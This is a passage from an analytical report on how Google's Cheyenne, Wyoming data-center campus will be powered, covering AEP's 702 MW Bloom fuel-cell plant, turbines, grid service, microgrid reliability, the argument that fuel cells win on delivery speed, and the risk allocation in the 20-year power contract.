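Google's smaller campus probably doesn't explain why the plant is 702 MW rather than 900 MW, although the reductions are similar: 23% in floor area and 22% in power. AEP said in January that it was buying only "a substantial portion" of its 900 MW option, so it had probably settled on a smaller plant five months before Google redrew the site. Black Hills also kept describing the load as 1,800 MW after the buildings shrank.

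The leased land fits 900 MW better than 702 MW. At 900 MW, the yards would hold about 10 MW per acre, close to the 11 at AEP's planned plant in Hilliard. At 702 MW, they would hold about 8, which leaves some room for expansion or a more spacious layout.

measuredai gives a third figure, about 650 MW, for the fuel cells being connected. This could reflect an earlier version of the design, or it could be the output the owner expects from fuel cells rated at 702 MW in total. In the second case, output would be 93% of the rating, and the 7% difference would be a plausible allowance for wear and the plant's own consumption.

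### What makes up the 2.7 GW

Cheyenne Light, Fuel and Power, Black Hills' electric utility in Cheyenne, could not have taken on this campus as an ordinary new customer. Its record peak demand, set in July 2026, was 439 MW. AEP's fuel cells alone would have a capacity 1.6 times that peak, and the campus would draw about four times the peak. The peak of around 300 MW given in a Black Hills presentation by Schlachter (2026) looks out of date. It is close to the peak three years before the July record, which must have been about 312 MW because the record was 40.7% higher.

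Companies other than Google are also seeking power for data centers in the Cheyenne area. Howland (2026), in *Bright Horizon utility lands Microsoft data center deals amid Wyoming buildout*, reports that Cheyenne Light is working on 3,000 MW of data centers in the near term, with another 2,500 MW in "emerging opportunities".

Black Hills announced its long-term agreements with Google on 6 October 2026. It had been preparing for the campus since April, when it agreed to reserve generating equipment with money advanced by the customer. The agreements run through 2048, as does a 20-year sale of power from a fuel-cell plant that reaches full operation at the end of 2028. Enerdata's *Black Hills signs deal with Google to supply 2.7 GW* (2026) estimates that the project needs about 2.7 gigawatts (GW), or 2,700 MW, of resources and forecasts that demand will rise between 2027 and 2030. According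 to Williams, the supply consists of up to 590 MW of grid service and about 2,100 MW of contracted resources that Black Hills will manage through a private microgrid, a local network of generators and loads that can run apart from the public grid.

These figures describe the power supply, which exceeds demand so that the campus can keep running when equipment fails. Some reports don't distinguish supply from demand. ServerNews calls the campus a 2.7 GW data center, while MATR's *Google Commits $17 Billion to Wyoming Data Center Expansion* (2026), a digest of local reporting, calls it a 702 MW one.

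AEP's 702 MW is probably part of the 2,100 MW. The 590 MW and the 2,100 MW already add up to the whole 2.7 GW, so adding the fuel cells would bring the total to about 3.4 GW, a figure that appears in none of the companies' announcements. According to a July filing by Cheyenne Power Hub to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), Black Hills would also buy the fuel cells' entire output, which would make them a contracted resource. Black Hills stresses that the fuel cells are separately owned, which fits this reading because it would not own a resource it only contracts for.

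The air permit Wyoming issued in July allows gas turbines totaling 2,200 MW at the site's altitude, so turbines alone could account for the 2,100 MW. However, 24 of the 42 permitted turbines are temporary, and an amendment Tallgrass has requested would lower the total to 1,830 MW.

If the fuel cells are inside the 2,100 MW, the supply looks roughly like this:

| Source | Owner | Capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|
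| Fuel cells | Cheyenne Fuel Cell, LLC | 702 |
| Two large combined-cycle units | Tallgrass | 1,160 |
| Other contracted resources, probably smaller turbines | Probably Tallgrass | About 240 |
| Grid service | Black Hills | Up to 590 |
| Total | | About 2,690 |

The 240 MW figure comes from subtracting the fuel cells and the two large units from 2,100 MW, and no announcement confirms it. Mitsubishi Power, which makes the turbines in the two large units, expects about 1,150 MW from the pair, and the permit rates each unit at 580 MW.

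Black Hills also plans to spend $1.8 billion on its own gas-fired capacity (Pattanaik, 2026, *Black Hills to invest $1.8bn in gas power for Google data centre*). That capacity probably backs the 590 MW of grid service, since Tallgrass owns the turbines on the campus. The grid service may therefore come mostly from another new gas plant.

The project's total was also 2.7 GW in January 2026, but Cleanview then listed 900 MW of fuel cells and about 1,800 MW of turbines, with no grid service. Combining that older breakdown with the October agreements would count some of the supply twice.

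### How the electricity would reach Google

Tallgrass, AEP's subsidiary and Black Hills would send power through one substation on Tallgrass's land. According to measuredai, high-voltage lines of 1,000 to 2,000 feet would connect the fuel cells and turbines to the substation, and about twenty lines of 1.5 miles each would run from there to the data center. Two more lines, each half a mile long, would connect the substation to Black Hills' new Robinson Substation and the public grid.

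Tallgrass has described this arrangement in two ways. In its air-permit application, it calls the gas plant "behind-the-meter", meaning that the plant is on the customer's side of the utility's meter and the customer uses its power without buying it from the utility. In the FERC filing, Black Hills buys all the power from the turbines and fuel cells and resells it to Google at retail. measuredai argues that the FERC version governs the commercial relationship, which seems right because that filing covers who sells the power, while the air application covers emissions.

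Google would have a contract for AEP's output and receive that output through Black Hills. Presumably the utility delivers the power and the contracts determine who pays whom. The filing predates the October agreements, so the parties may have changed the details since.

The generators could send at most 600 MW to the wider grid. Black Hills will provide 590 MW of service in the other direction, and the two figures may be close because both depend on the same connection.

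### When a generator fails

Supply and demand on an electrical network have to match at every moment. If a large turbine shuts down suddenly, the remaining generators briefly supply less power than the data center draws. The turbines still spinning begin to slow, which lowers the frequency of the alternating current. If the frequency falls too far, protective equipment disconnects more machines, and the network can collapse within seconds.

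A well-designed microgrid handles this in stages. Batteries respond within a fraction of a second. More power comes from the grid, and generators with spare capacity increase their output over the next seconds and minutes. Backup turbines start and take over from the batteries. Tallgrass's plan includes small, fast-starting turbines derived from jet engines, which would power the first buildings and later back up the large units.

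If the public grid has a problem, the microgrid can disconnect and run alone. This requires enough on-site capacity and some equipment that can set the frequency without an outside signal.

The supply in the table could survive the loss of any one large source with the campus at its full 1,800 MW:

| What is lost | Capacity left (MW) | Margin over 1,800 MW |
|---|---|---|
| One large combined-cycle unit | 2,110 | +310 |
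| The grid connection | 2,100 | +300 |
| All the fuel cells | 1,988 | +188 |
| The grid connection and one large unit | 1,520 | −280 |
| All the fuel cells and one large unit | 1,408 | −392 |

These figures are sums of ratings, and the real margins would be smaller once the fuel cells had aged. In the last two cases, Google would have to start backup generators or reduce its computing. It could postpone work such as training a model more easily than it could stop answering searches.

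Black Hills' tariff for large customers requires a similar margin. Each customer must maintain capacity of at least 115% of its peak monthly load. For a load of 1,800 MW, that is 2,070 MW, slightly less than the 2,100 MW that Black Hills will manage through the microgrid. Black Hills Energy also lists "customer-owned, behind-the-meter dispatchable generation onsite" among the tariff's requirements, meaning generators the customer can turn on when needed. This is hard to reconcile with measuredai's account, in which Google owns no generation at Cheyenne and has only batteries on its side of the meter. Google may have to add backup generators, or its agreement may meet the requirement in some other way.

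The worst single failure would be a loss of gas, because the fuel cells and turbines would share one 7.2-mile pipeline, a branch of Tallgrass's Rockies Express. The branch has ample capacity, about 419 billion Btu a day, of which the fuel cells would need about 28%. But an accident that closed it would stop all 2,100 MW from the fuel cells and turbines. The grid connection could then supply less than a third of the campus, and only if the generators supplying it still had gas.

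### Following the load of AI chips

Training a large AI model makes power demand unusually variable. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, drawing close to their maximum power, then pause together to exchange results. Demand can drop and recover within a second, and this cycle can repeat for weeks.

A fuel cell's current can change almost instantly, but its fuel supply takes longer to adjust. If the current jumps before more gas arrives, the anode runs short of fuel, which damages it. If the current suddenly drops, unused fuel passes through and burns, heating parts that need a steady temperature. The control system therefore has to change the current and the gas flow together, over seconds or minutes. Solid oxide fuel cells can follow the slow rise and fall of a day's demand, but they need help with swings that last a second.

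Batteries can provide that help, and they don't need to store much energy to handle short swings. If a tenth of the campus's load, 180 MW, disappears for one second, the surplus is only 0.05 MWh, about as much as a small electric car's battery holds. But the batteries must be powerful enough to absorb 180 MW at once. Covering for a failed 580 MW unit during the ten minutes it might take to start a backup turbine requires about 97 MWh, far more than a battery system bought only to smooth the chips' demand could supply.

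The turbines' heavy rotors store energy as they spin and release some of it when demand jumps, which slows the fall in frequency. Fuel cells have no rotor to do this and feed the network through electronic converters. The small turbines can also start and stop more readily than a fuel-cell plant, whose cells would lose some of their life each time they cooled and reheated. A sensible operator would keep the fuel cells' output fairly steady and let batteries and turbines handle the variation, which would also help AEP's plant reach a high capacity factor.

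The public grid is less able to absorb swings in the campus's demand than one might expect from its 590 MW. A 180 MW swing equals 41% of Cheyenne Light's record peak, so Black Hills has good reason to want the campus to smooth its own demand, even though the utility is connected to the rest of the western grid.

### Local support and opposition

Laramie County's government has backed the project, and its commissioners approved the site plans unanimously. Google has offered to pay local taxes and fund grants for science and technical education (Udinmwen, 2026, *Google pledges millions in local taxes and STEM grants for Wyoming project*). The plans put the peak construction workforce at 2,500 for Google's data center, half of what Crusoe had projected, and 2,740 for Tallgrass's power plant. Mitsubishi Power expects the power plant to have just over 100 permanent jobs.

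Residents have reason to worry about their electricity bills when one customer needs four times the power of everyone else combined. Google has promised to pay for all the power and infrastructure its project requires. Black Hills says service to such customers "is fully self-supporting", and Cowboy State Daily's *How Black Hills Energy Is Preparing For Surge* (2026) describes the company's policy of having data centers build or contract for their own generation. Google's promise will protect residents most if it also holds when costs overrun or the project's demand falls short of the forecast.

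Water use is another concern because the region is dry. Google has promised to "minimize strain on local water resources" (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Google commits to spending $17B on AI data centers in Wyoming*) and plans to cool its buildings with air. At the January hearing, the developers said each data center would use less water than three households once its cooling system had been filled.

The campus's permanent industrial well is permitted to pump up to 315 million gallons a year, enough for nearly 3,000 typical American households. Four buildings using as much as three households each would need less than half a percent of that. The developers may have wanted a large reserve, but the gap means residents are relying on a promise rather than a legal limit to keep water use that low. The first annual readings from the wells are due in February 2027, too early to show how much water a working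 data center uses.

Google has also responded to concern about emissions with a plan to capture carbon dioxide. MATR reports that the company engaged more than 200 residents amid political opposition and scepticism about AI data centers, and Udinmwen discusses the investment in the context of voters' rejection of data centers in the November 2026 midterms. The conversations with residents show that Google sought local opinion, but not how many of those residents supported the project afterward. The county had already approved the zoning and the first site plans by then. It did so at least four months before its planning director mentioned Google at a public hearing.

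## Why fuel cells: the argument from speed

A new combined-cycle plant would use less gas than Bloom's cells, so Google's reason for buying 20 years of fuel-cell electricity probably isn't efficiency. Bloom's sales pitch is mostly about time. K.R. Sridhar, its founder and chief executive, makes the case to investors every quarter, and it rests on four premises:

1. A large grid connection takes longer than the owner of a data center can wait.
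2. Gas turbines, the usual way to generate power on site, have long delivery times.
3. Bloom can deliver sooner.
4. A late data center costs its owner more than expensive electricity does.

If all four are true, a company in a hurry should buy fuel cells even at a higher price. There is decent evidence for each in 2026, but they describe some of Bloom's other customers better than they do the Cheyenne plant.

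### Waiting for the grid

Connecting a data center to the grid takes years, and building new power plants can easily take more than five, according to Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on this market. Developers used to get large connections cheaply because the grid had spare capacity. Holbrook et al. argue that a new gigawatt-scale data center now needs about a gigawatt of new generation.

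A utility that must build a gas plant before it can serve a customer has to wait for turbines like every other buyer, so much of the delay in getting grid power comes from waiting for generating equipment.

In Cheyenne the premise clearly holds, since a utility with a record peak of 439 MW had no 1,800 MW to spare.

Many data centers use on-site generators as a bridge until the utility finishes the connection, then keep the generators as backup. Elon Musk's company xAI did this with its first large data center in Memphis. Google's contract runs for 20 years, which is longer than a bridge would require.

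### Waiting for turbines

A Morningstar analyst quoted by Utility Dive said in November 2024 that a gas turbine took three years from order to delivery. The wait seems to have grown since. On Bloom's second-quarter call in 2026, Sridhar said that "legacy suppliers" had backlogs stretching to 2029 and beyond, according to StatementDog's transcript, *Bloom Energy Corporation (BE) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Sridhar sells a competing product, but AEP's purchases also suggest a long wait. By July the utility had lined up about 13 GW of turbines to be installed through 2031, as Sonal C. Patel (2026) of POWER Magazine reported in *AEP Plans $4 Billion Fuel Cell Power Plant for Google*.

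Those 13 GW also weaken the case for fuel cells. AEP has bought about 16 times as much turbine capacity as fuel-cell capacity, so it evidently considers turbines worth waiting for. A long backlog mainly hurts late buyers, because companies that reserved turbines early can take delivery on schedule. Holbrook and colleagues also describe an emerging secondary market in turbines ordered for projects that failed.

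A developer who can't get a large turbine also has alternatives to fuel cells. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with orders of several hundred megawatts for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier. Many make reciprocating engines, which use pistons like a truck's engine. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has more than 500 such engines of 4.25 MW each, over 2,100 MW in all, and was about to start operating in September 2026.

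AEP has turned to a third kind of machine, the linear generator, in which fuel and air react without a flame and push magnets back and forth through copper coils. The manufacturer, Mainspring Energy, announced a deal with AEP for up to 1.6 GW in October, one day before AEP named Google as the buyer of the Cheyenne plant's electricity. According to Power Online's *Mainspring Energy Signs Landmark 1.6 GW Agreement With AEP* (2026), AEP has bought only the first 190 MW, or 12% of the total. AEP's original agreement with Bloom was similar, with 10% firm and the rest optional. Bill Fehrman, AEP's chief executive, gave a familiar reason for the purchase, that the machines can add capacity "quickly and efficiently".

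Google has agreed to buy 396 MW of geothermal power from Fervo Energy's Cape Station project in Utah. Fervo drills into hot rock, opens cracks in it and circulates water through them to bring up heat. According to Canary Media's *Fervo and Google sign world’s largest deal for next-gen geothermal*, the power is meant for a Google data center in Utah. The plans for that data center are not final, according to JPT's *Fervo, Google Sign 396-MW Agreement*.

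| Technology | Buyer and size | Status | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells (Bloom) | AEP for Google, 702 MW in Wyoming | Cells bought; plant not built | Full operation by end of 2028 |
| Gas turbines | AEP, about 13 GW | Secured | Through 2031 |
| Turbines derived from jet engines | Google, 930 MW in Armstrong County, Texas | Being deployed off-grid | No date announced in the coverage |
| Reciprocating engines | OpenAI, over 2,100 MW in Texas | Installed at least in part | Start imminent in September 2026 |
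| Linear generators (Mainspring) | AEP, up to 1,600 MW | 190 MW bought; the rest optional | First units from 2027, the rest through 2034 |
| Geothermal (Fervo) | Google, 396 MW in Utah | Power purchase agreement signed | Expected in 2028 |
| More geothermal (Fervo) | Google, about 600 MW | Option only | By June 2030 |

Judging by the announced dates, the Cheyenne fuel cells are not especially quick to deploy. Fervo expects to drill its wells and deliver geothermal power in 2028, the same year AEP's plant is due to reach full operation. But the projects are of different kinds, and the fuel cells might have been available sooner than AEP's schedule required.

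### How quickly Bloom delivers

Bloom's favorite example is an Oracle data center, where Sridhar told investors that Bloom delivered power within 55 days. 董's Chinese report on Bloom's third-quarter call, *晚一季度交电，客户损失上百亿美元* (roughly, "Deliver power a quarter late and customers lose over $10 billion"), places the site in Utah. Neither account gives the size of the installation, which matters because delivering a few hundred megawatts in 55 days would be much harder than delivering a few.

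The cloud company Nebius is a more useful case because Bloom has described the steps. Nebius signed a contract for its US data centers in May 2026. The planning board in New Jersey approved the fuel cells within three months, and the first power was ready two months later. Five months from contract to first power is very fast for this industry and fits the six to nine months that Bloom executives quoted in 2024, although first power does not mean the plant is finished.

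Nebius had ordered other equipment before it switched to fuel cells. Sridhar presents the switch as a victory over turbines and engines, while Holbrook and colleagues call it an emergency move to a cleaner technology after trouble with permits. Both descriptions can be true. US air rules put a gas plant through a long federal review if it could emit more than 250 tons a year of any one pollutant, or 100 tons for a combined-cycle plant. Fuel cells emit much less nitrogen oxide than turbines or engines, so a developer can install more of them before reaching the limit. Part of Bloom's speed advantage therefore comes from easier permitting, and would remain even if turbines were available immediately.

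Sridhar goes too far, though, if, as 董 reports, he said that Bloom's machines need no air-pollution permit. BFC Power applied for one at Cheyenne in September 2025, and Bloom's largest planned project has been waiting months for one.

### What the factories can make

Bloom prints its cells in Fremont, California, and assembles its servers in Newark, Delaware. Utility Dive reported that the company was on track to double its capacity to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026, and Fortune (2025) gave the eventual goal as 10 GW a year. At 2 GW a year, the factories could make all 702 MW for Cheyenne in a little over four months if they made nothing else.

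They do have other things to make. At a five-year life, the roughly 2,000 MW of Bloom cells already in the field would need about 400 MW of replacements a year. New orders come on top of that, and the headlines about them mix purchases with options and money:

| Customer or partner | Headline | What is firm |
|---|---|---|
| AEP | Up to 1,000 MW | About 800 MW, if all of Cheyenne's cells come from the option |
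| Oracle | Up to 2,800 MW | 1,200 MW, which Bloom is installing |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico (Oracle is the tenant) | Up to 2,450 MW | Unclear; may overlap with Oracle's agreement |
| Brookfield | $25 billion | Financing for future projects, with no order attached |
| Equinix | More than 100 MW at 19 data centers | Installed over about a decade |
| Nebius | US data centers | Contract signed; first power ready in New Jersey |

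The Oracle figures come from Particle.news' *Oracle Chooses Bloom Energy Fuel Cells*, and ServerNews gives the same ones. Adding Jupiter to them could count some capacity twice. Oracle's agreement leaves 1,600 MW beyond the 1,200 MW already contracted, which is too little for all of Jupiter, so either some of the contracted cells are for Jupiter or Oracle would have to enlarge the agreement again.

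Brookfield, an investment firm, began its arrangement with Bloom at $5 billion in October 2025 and expanded it to $25 billion in mid-2026, as Proctor (2026) reported in *Brookfield, Bloom Energy Expand AI Infrastructure Partnership to $25 Billion*. Brookfield buys the fuel cells, and the data center pays for power over time. Sridhar calls the money a "financial shelf" that customers will draw on at their own pace. At Cheyenne's cost of about $4 billion for 702 MW, $25 billion would pay for roughly 4,400 MW. But if Brookfield paid for some of Oracle's fuel cells, adding the Brookfield and Oracle totals would count those cells twice.

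AEP's and Oracle's firm orders total about 2,000 MW, or a year of production at Bloom's 2026 target, and Bloom has already delivered some of that capacity. If both companies took everything in their agreements and Jupiter were added, the total would be 6,250 MW, or just over three years of production. A new customer behind all those orders would wait about as long as Morningstar's estimate of the wait for a turbine in 2024.

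Bloom says it will expand before this happens. It has stopped giving capacity figures, and Sridhar told analysts in the summer only that capacity would not be "a constraint". Reported capital expenditure so far in 2026 is $231 million, four times as much as the year before, and most of it went to the two factories. The finance chief expects start-up costs to reduce margins in 2027, which suggests that much of the new capacity is still to come.

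Sales give a rough check on Bloom's actual production. AEP agreed to pay about $2.65 billion for its cells, and Bloom's product revenue in the third quarter was about $1.07 billion. If AEP's purchase covers all 702 MW and other customers pay a similar price, Bloom sold about 280 MW in the quarter, a rate of about 1,100 MW a year. The figure would be higher if other customers paid less per megawatt. That rate is a big increase for a company that had deployed 1,500 MW in total by October 2025, but it's well short of 2 GW a year.

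A scandium shortage could also slow expansion, because Bloom's ceramic contains the metal and the world produces little of it. The company says it sees enough supply for 25 GW of cells, which is plenty at today's pace but would last only two and a half years at 10 GW a year.

### Project Jupiter: finished buildings without power

Fast delivery can matter little in the choice of fuel cells, as Project Jupiter shows. The developers of this campus for OpenAI's computing, near Santa Teresa, New Mexico, first planned to power it with gas turbines and diesel generators. They switched to Bloom fuel cells in the spring of 2026. ConstructConnect's *Oracle Drops Gas-Turbine Plan for Its Massive Project Jupiter* links the switch to regulatory opposition, after the State Land Office refused permits for the gas pipeline in March. Oracle emphasized lower emissions and water use.

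Fuel cells need gas too, so the switch did not avoid the pipeline delay. The pipeline's owner moved the in-service date from 15 August 2026 to 1 February 2027, and the state land commissioner has refused the route twice, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026). KANW (2026) describes early 2027 as the soonest possible date.

The air permit is also late. Oracle (2026) urged New Mexico to approve the revised application in July. Gentin (2026) reports in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* that the developers and the state asked in November to postpone the public hearing, while finished buildings on the site still had no power. In *Cracks in the Pipe*, an analysis for the energy-data firm Enverus, Nevokshonoff contrasts these problems with Bloom's 55-day promise.

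None of this was Bloom's fault, and Bloom can limit the damage to its own business. Its servers are identical, so it can send them to another site, and Sridhar says it can redirect them even when they are already on a truck. That makes delivery more reliable for other customers, but the customer in New Mexico still has no electricity.

### What a year's head start is worth

The claim that delay costs more than dear power is easy to test with arithmetic, at least roughly. Suppose electricity from the Cheyenne plant costs $50 per MWh more than the slower alternative. That is a deliberately high guess, comparable to the whole wholesale price of power in much of the United States. At a 90% capacity factor, the premium comes to:

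5.53 million MWh × $50 = $277 million a year

Google would pay the premium for 20 years in exchange for a one-time head start. Discounted at 10% a year, the premiums are worth about $2.4 billion at the start of the contract.

The other side of the comparison is the value of running the data center sooner. This comparison assumes that the plant supports 500 MW of computing, with the rest of its output going to cooling and losses. Two published figures can be used to estimate what that computing might earn. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, at gross margins above 90%. Sridhar quoted Nvidia's chief executive as saying that each quarter of delay costs a gigawatt-scale data center $10 billion in lost revenue, or $40 billion a year.

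Both figures come from businesses that benefit from the boom, so the table adds a much lower one, calculated by assuming that Google would install the chips elsewhere during the delay and lose only a 10% annual return on the idle site. The plant's 39% share of the $17 billion investment is $6.6 billion.

| Value of a year's earlier operation | Value for 500 MW | Head start that repays one year's premium | Head start that repays all 20 years |
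|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion per GW, 90% margin | $45 billion | 2 days | 19 days |
| $40 billion per GW | $20 billion | 5 days | 43 days |
| 10% return on the idle site | $0.66 billion | 5 months | 3.6 years |

The first two rows show that the price of power is almost irrelevant. Holbrook and colleagues reach the same conclusion because a power plant for a gigawatt of computing costs about $5 billion, which an AI company could earn back in 20 days. Even at double that price, building the plant would be an easy decision.

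The figures in those rows are too high for Google. They are calculated as if every chip would be in use from the first day, running AI services sold at today's prices. Some of Google's chips will train models or answer searches, which earn money less directly, and prices may fall as more data centers open. The $40 billion is also revenue, before subtracting the cost of the chips. And chips that don't go to Wyoming can earn money elsewhere if Google has a building with spare power.

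The third row is probably too pessimistic, because the industry lacks buildings with spare power. A tenth of the Nvidia figure would be $2 billion a year for this plant, and a head start of 14 months would then repay the whole 20-year premium. So the premise holds even if AI revenue is far below the Nvidia figure, provided that the fuel cells bring the opening forward by a year or more. If the buildings aren't ready or the gas hasn't arrived, the premium buys no head start.

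By the Nvidia benchmark, the delay to Jupiter's pipeline would cost about $24 billion, based on Holbrook and colleagues' estimate of 1.3 GW of computing at the campus. KANW reports that the pipeline's original price was $60 million.

### The schedule at Cheyenne

AEP bought the cells in January 2026 and plans full operation by the end of 2028, almost three years later. Morningstar estimated in 2024 that getting a turbine would take just as long. The turbine would still need to be installed after it arrived.

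AEP says the buyer asked for the extra time when the two sides extended their deadline in June, the month Crusoe left the project, so the gap doesn't show that the cells are slow. The first part of the campus is due in early 2028, so a fuel-cell plant completed in 2027 would have had little to power.

But if the customer wasn't ready, Bloom's speed can't have been worth much to it either. If Bloom could deliver within nine months and had spare capacity, as it claimed, AEP could have ordered in early 2028 and still had the plant finished that year. A plant this large would take longer, perhaps twice as long, but AEP could still have waited until mid-2027. Instead, it committed $2.65 billion without conditions in January 2026. It may have wanted to fix the price or use its option while the terms were good. It may also have doubted, reasonably given Oracle's growing orders, that Bloom would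 still have spare capacity in 2027.

Tallgrass plans more turbine capacity at Cheyenne than AEP plans fuel-cell capacity, so the fuel cells are not replacing turbines there. The developer also chose small turbines for the first buildings, which need power most urgently.

The speed argument still works if it is limited to the last part of the plant's power. Tallgrass may have secured all the large turbines it could get for 2028, and Google wanted about 700 MW more. A new turbine order in January 2026 would have joined a backlog that, according to Sridhar, already reached 2029. AEP held an option on 900 MW of fuel cells that it could use immediately. Fuel cells would then be the quickest way to add the extra power, even though the turbines start first and the whole plant takes three years. None of the companies has given this explanation, but it fits the dates better than the 55-day story does.

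## The 20-year contract and who bears the risk

When AEP ordered the fuel cells in January 2026, it committed to paying about $2.65 billion even if the plant's customer dropped out. The sale of the electricity depended on certain conditions, and AEP told investors that if they were not met, it would "be financially compensated for all capital and costs incurred". It did not say who would pay, though presumably the customer would.

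The refund covers money AEP has spent, with no mention of lost profit. If the parties meet the conditions, the sale becomes binding and the refund presumably lapses. From then on AEP depends on the terms of the 20-year contract, which neither company has published. AEP has therefore disclosed far less about its risk in the two decades after the plant opens than about its risk in 2026.

### What AEP has disclosed

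Google is to take all of the plant's output for 20 years, so AEP can't sell any of it to someone else. That commitment leaves open what Google would owe for power it didn't want.

A take-or-pay clause would settle that, because it obliges a buyer to pay for the power on offer even if it uses none. Ehsan (2026), in *Google Is Spending $17 Billion on a Wyoming Data Center*, writes that the contract is take-or-pay, but the terms AEP has disclosed do not confirm it. AEP has proposed similar terms in its regulated territories, where large customers would commit for as long as 20 years and might have to pay for 80–90% of their contracted demand even if they use less. But those tariffs are for customers on AEP's own grid, and it may have negotiated different terms for a single plant in Wyoming.

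Ehsan also reports that AEP's management expects the plant to contribute to earnings in 2027, before the first part of the campus is due to open. Those earnings could come from Google paying for cells it can't yet use, which would mean the contract charges for availability. They could equally be compensation for delay.

The original contract had a deadline of 30 June 2026. On AEP's second-quarter call, Bill Fehrman told investors that the two sides had amended the agreement so that AEP would be "adequately compensated" for the extra time the customer wanted (Statementdog's transcript, *美國電力 (AEP) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). AEP is also due a further payment or other benefit if the revised conditions are not met. AEP has not disclosed the amount.

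The amendment moved the deadline for the conditions to December 2026, yet Fehrman called December the "original" milestone and said it "remains intact". Perhaps the contract always had a first deadline in June and a final one in December, and the amendment let the customer use the time between them.

Fehrman also disclosed that the customer may put the fuel cells somewhere else if the Cheyenne site does not go ahead. So Google is more firmly committed to the fuel cells than to Wyoming. Bloom's servers are easy to move, which allows an option that few power plants of this size could have. But the foundations, pipes and transformers would stay behind, and the new site would need its own permits and gas supply. AEP has not said whether it would own the cells at the new site or sell their power for the full 20 years.

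### The December deadline

It is unclear whether the parties have met the conditions, and AEP has not published a list of them. Conditions in such contracts usually include permits, control of the land and a supply of gas.

In July, Fehrman counted the Wyoming fuel cells among more than $10 billion of possible investments outside AEP's $78 billion five-year plan. By November, Ehsan was describing the plant as part of a $100 billion plan. Utilities tend to add a project to their plan when they expect to build it. Google has meanwhile acquired the campus site, which makes it much less likely to want the cells elsewhere.

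The project will therefore probably go ahead at Cheyenne. But the companies could have done all of this while a condition was still unmet, and after the June amendment, another extension would not be very surprising.

### How the risks usually divide

The table lists the main risks in a long-term contract for a gas-fueled plant. The second column describes common practice, which may differ from what AEP and Google agreed.

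| Risk | Who usually bears it | What AEP has disclosed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | The seller, unless the buyer causes the delay | Full operation planned by the end of 2028; compensation for the time the buyer requested | Penalties if AEP or Bloom is late |
| Cost overrun | The seller, if the price is fixed | About $2.65 billion for the cells and $4 billion in total | Whether Google's price rises with the cost |
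| Gas price | The buyer, if it supplies the gas or the price follows the gas market; otherwise the seller | Nothing | Who buys the gas |
| Poor performance | The seller, which tries to recover the loss from the manufacturer | Nothing specific to this plant | Guarantees of output and efficiency; who pays for new stacks |
| Falling demand | The buyer under take-or-pay; the seller if the buyer pays only for what it uses | Google takes all the output for 20 years | Minimum payments, resale rights and exit fees |
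| Buyer's default | The seller | The customer is "high investment grade" | Whether Alphabet guarantees the payments |

AEP already has a price for the fuel cells, which leaves about $1.35 billion of the $4 billion total exposed to cost overruns. If that part ran 20% over budget, the extra cost would be $270 million, or about 7% of the total.

Gas is a bigger risk because its price can change a lot over 20 years. At Bloom's average lifetime efficiency, the plant needs about 7 million Btu of gas per megawatt-hour, measured by the higher heating value that gas markets use. At 5.53 million MWh a year, each extra dollar per million Btu adds about $39 million to the annual gas bill. The US benchmark price rose by more than $4 per million Btu between January and August 2022, and a $4 rise would cost this plant about $155 million a year.

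Google probably bears most of the risk of rising gas prices, though this is a guess based on AEP's incentives. AEP could not easily fix the cost of gas for 20 years, so promising Google a fixed electricity price would expose it to large losses if gas prices rose. It would have good reason to prefer a price that follows the gas market or a tolling agreement, a common arrangement in which the buyer supplies the gas and pays the plant's owner a fee for turning it into electricity.

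Who buys the gas also affects who loses money when the cells wear. If efficiency averaged 50% instead of 54%, the plant would need 8% more gas, which would cost about $12 million a year at $4 per million Btu. Under a tolling agreement, Google would pay for the extra gas unless AEP had guaranteed the efficiency. A shortfall in output would hurt AEP more directly if Google pays by the megawatt-hour. At a capacity factor of 84%, AEP would have about 12% less electricity to sell than at 95%. Bloom has guaranteed both output and efficiency to other customers and may well have done so here, but AEP has not said whether it did.

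Default is the smallest of these risks if Alphabet backs the contract. By Ehsan's figures, Alphabet's capital spending was $51.36 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about the price of the whole plant every week. But large companies often sign contracts through subsidiaries with few assets, and Google used one to file its site plans at Cheyenne. AEP described the customer itself as "high investment grade", so either the company that signed has a strong credit rating or AEP was counting a guarantee from one that does.

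### If Google no longer needs the power in year eight

If the plant opens on schedule and Google no longer needs the electricity after eight years, at the end of 2036, twelve years of the contract would remain. Google's chips might have become far more efficient by then, or it might have moved the work elsewhere. AEP warns its investors that data-center demand "may not materialize as expected".

A mortgage calculation gives a rough idea of the money at stake. It assumes the owners invest $4 billion and Google's payments, after fuel and maintenance costs, repay that sum over 20 years with 8% interest. The 8% rate is an assumption because AEP has not published its expected return.

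Annual payment = $4 billion ÷ 9.82 = $407 million

Value of the last 12 payments = $407 million × 7.54 = $3.07 billion

The two multipliers are the value of receiving one dollar a year for 20 years and for 12 years. More than three-quarters of the investment is still outstanding after eight years because, as with a mortgage, the early payments are mostly interest. The table shows who would bear the loss under four possible terms. The loss is valued at the end of year eight, before any resale of the power.

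| Terms | Google | AEP and Basalt | Bloom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-or-pay for all the power | Pays $3.1 billion over 12 years for power it doesn't need | Lose nothing while Google pays and the plant works | Keeps its service work if the plant runs |
| Minimum payment of 80% | Pays $2.5 billion | Lose $0.6 billion | Keeps most of its service work if the plant runs |
| Exit fee equal to the outstanding investment | Pays $3.1 billion at once | Recover their investment but must find a new use for the money | Loses its service work unless a new customer appears |
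| Payment only for power used | Pays nothing | Lose $3.1 billion | Loses its service work unless a new customer appears |

Resale would reduce these losses, but perhaps not by much. The campus can send at most 600 MW to the wider grid. If the market paid $10 per MWh more than the cost of gas and maintenance, sales would earn roughly $50 million a year after those costs, worth about $0.4 billion over the 12 years. The cells might earn less than that because they would compete with more efficient combined-cycle plants. Another data center would be a better customer, and several companies want power near Cheyenne today. But if Google no longer needed 702 MW because demand for AI computing had collapsed, those companies would probably have spare power too.

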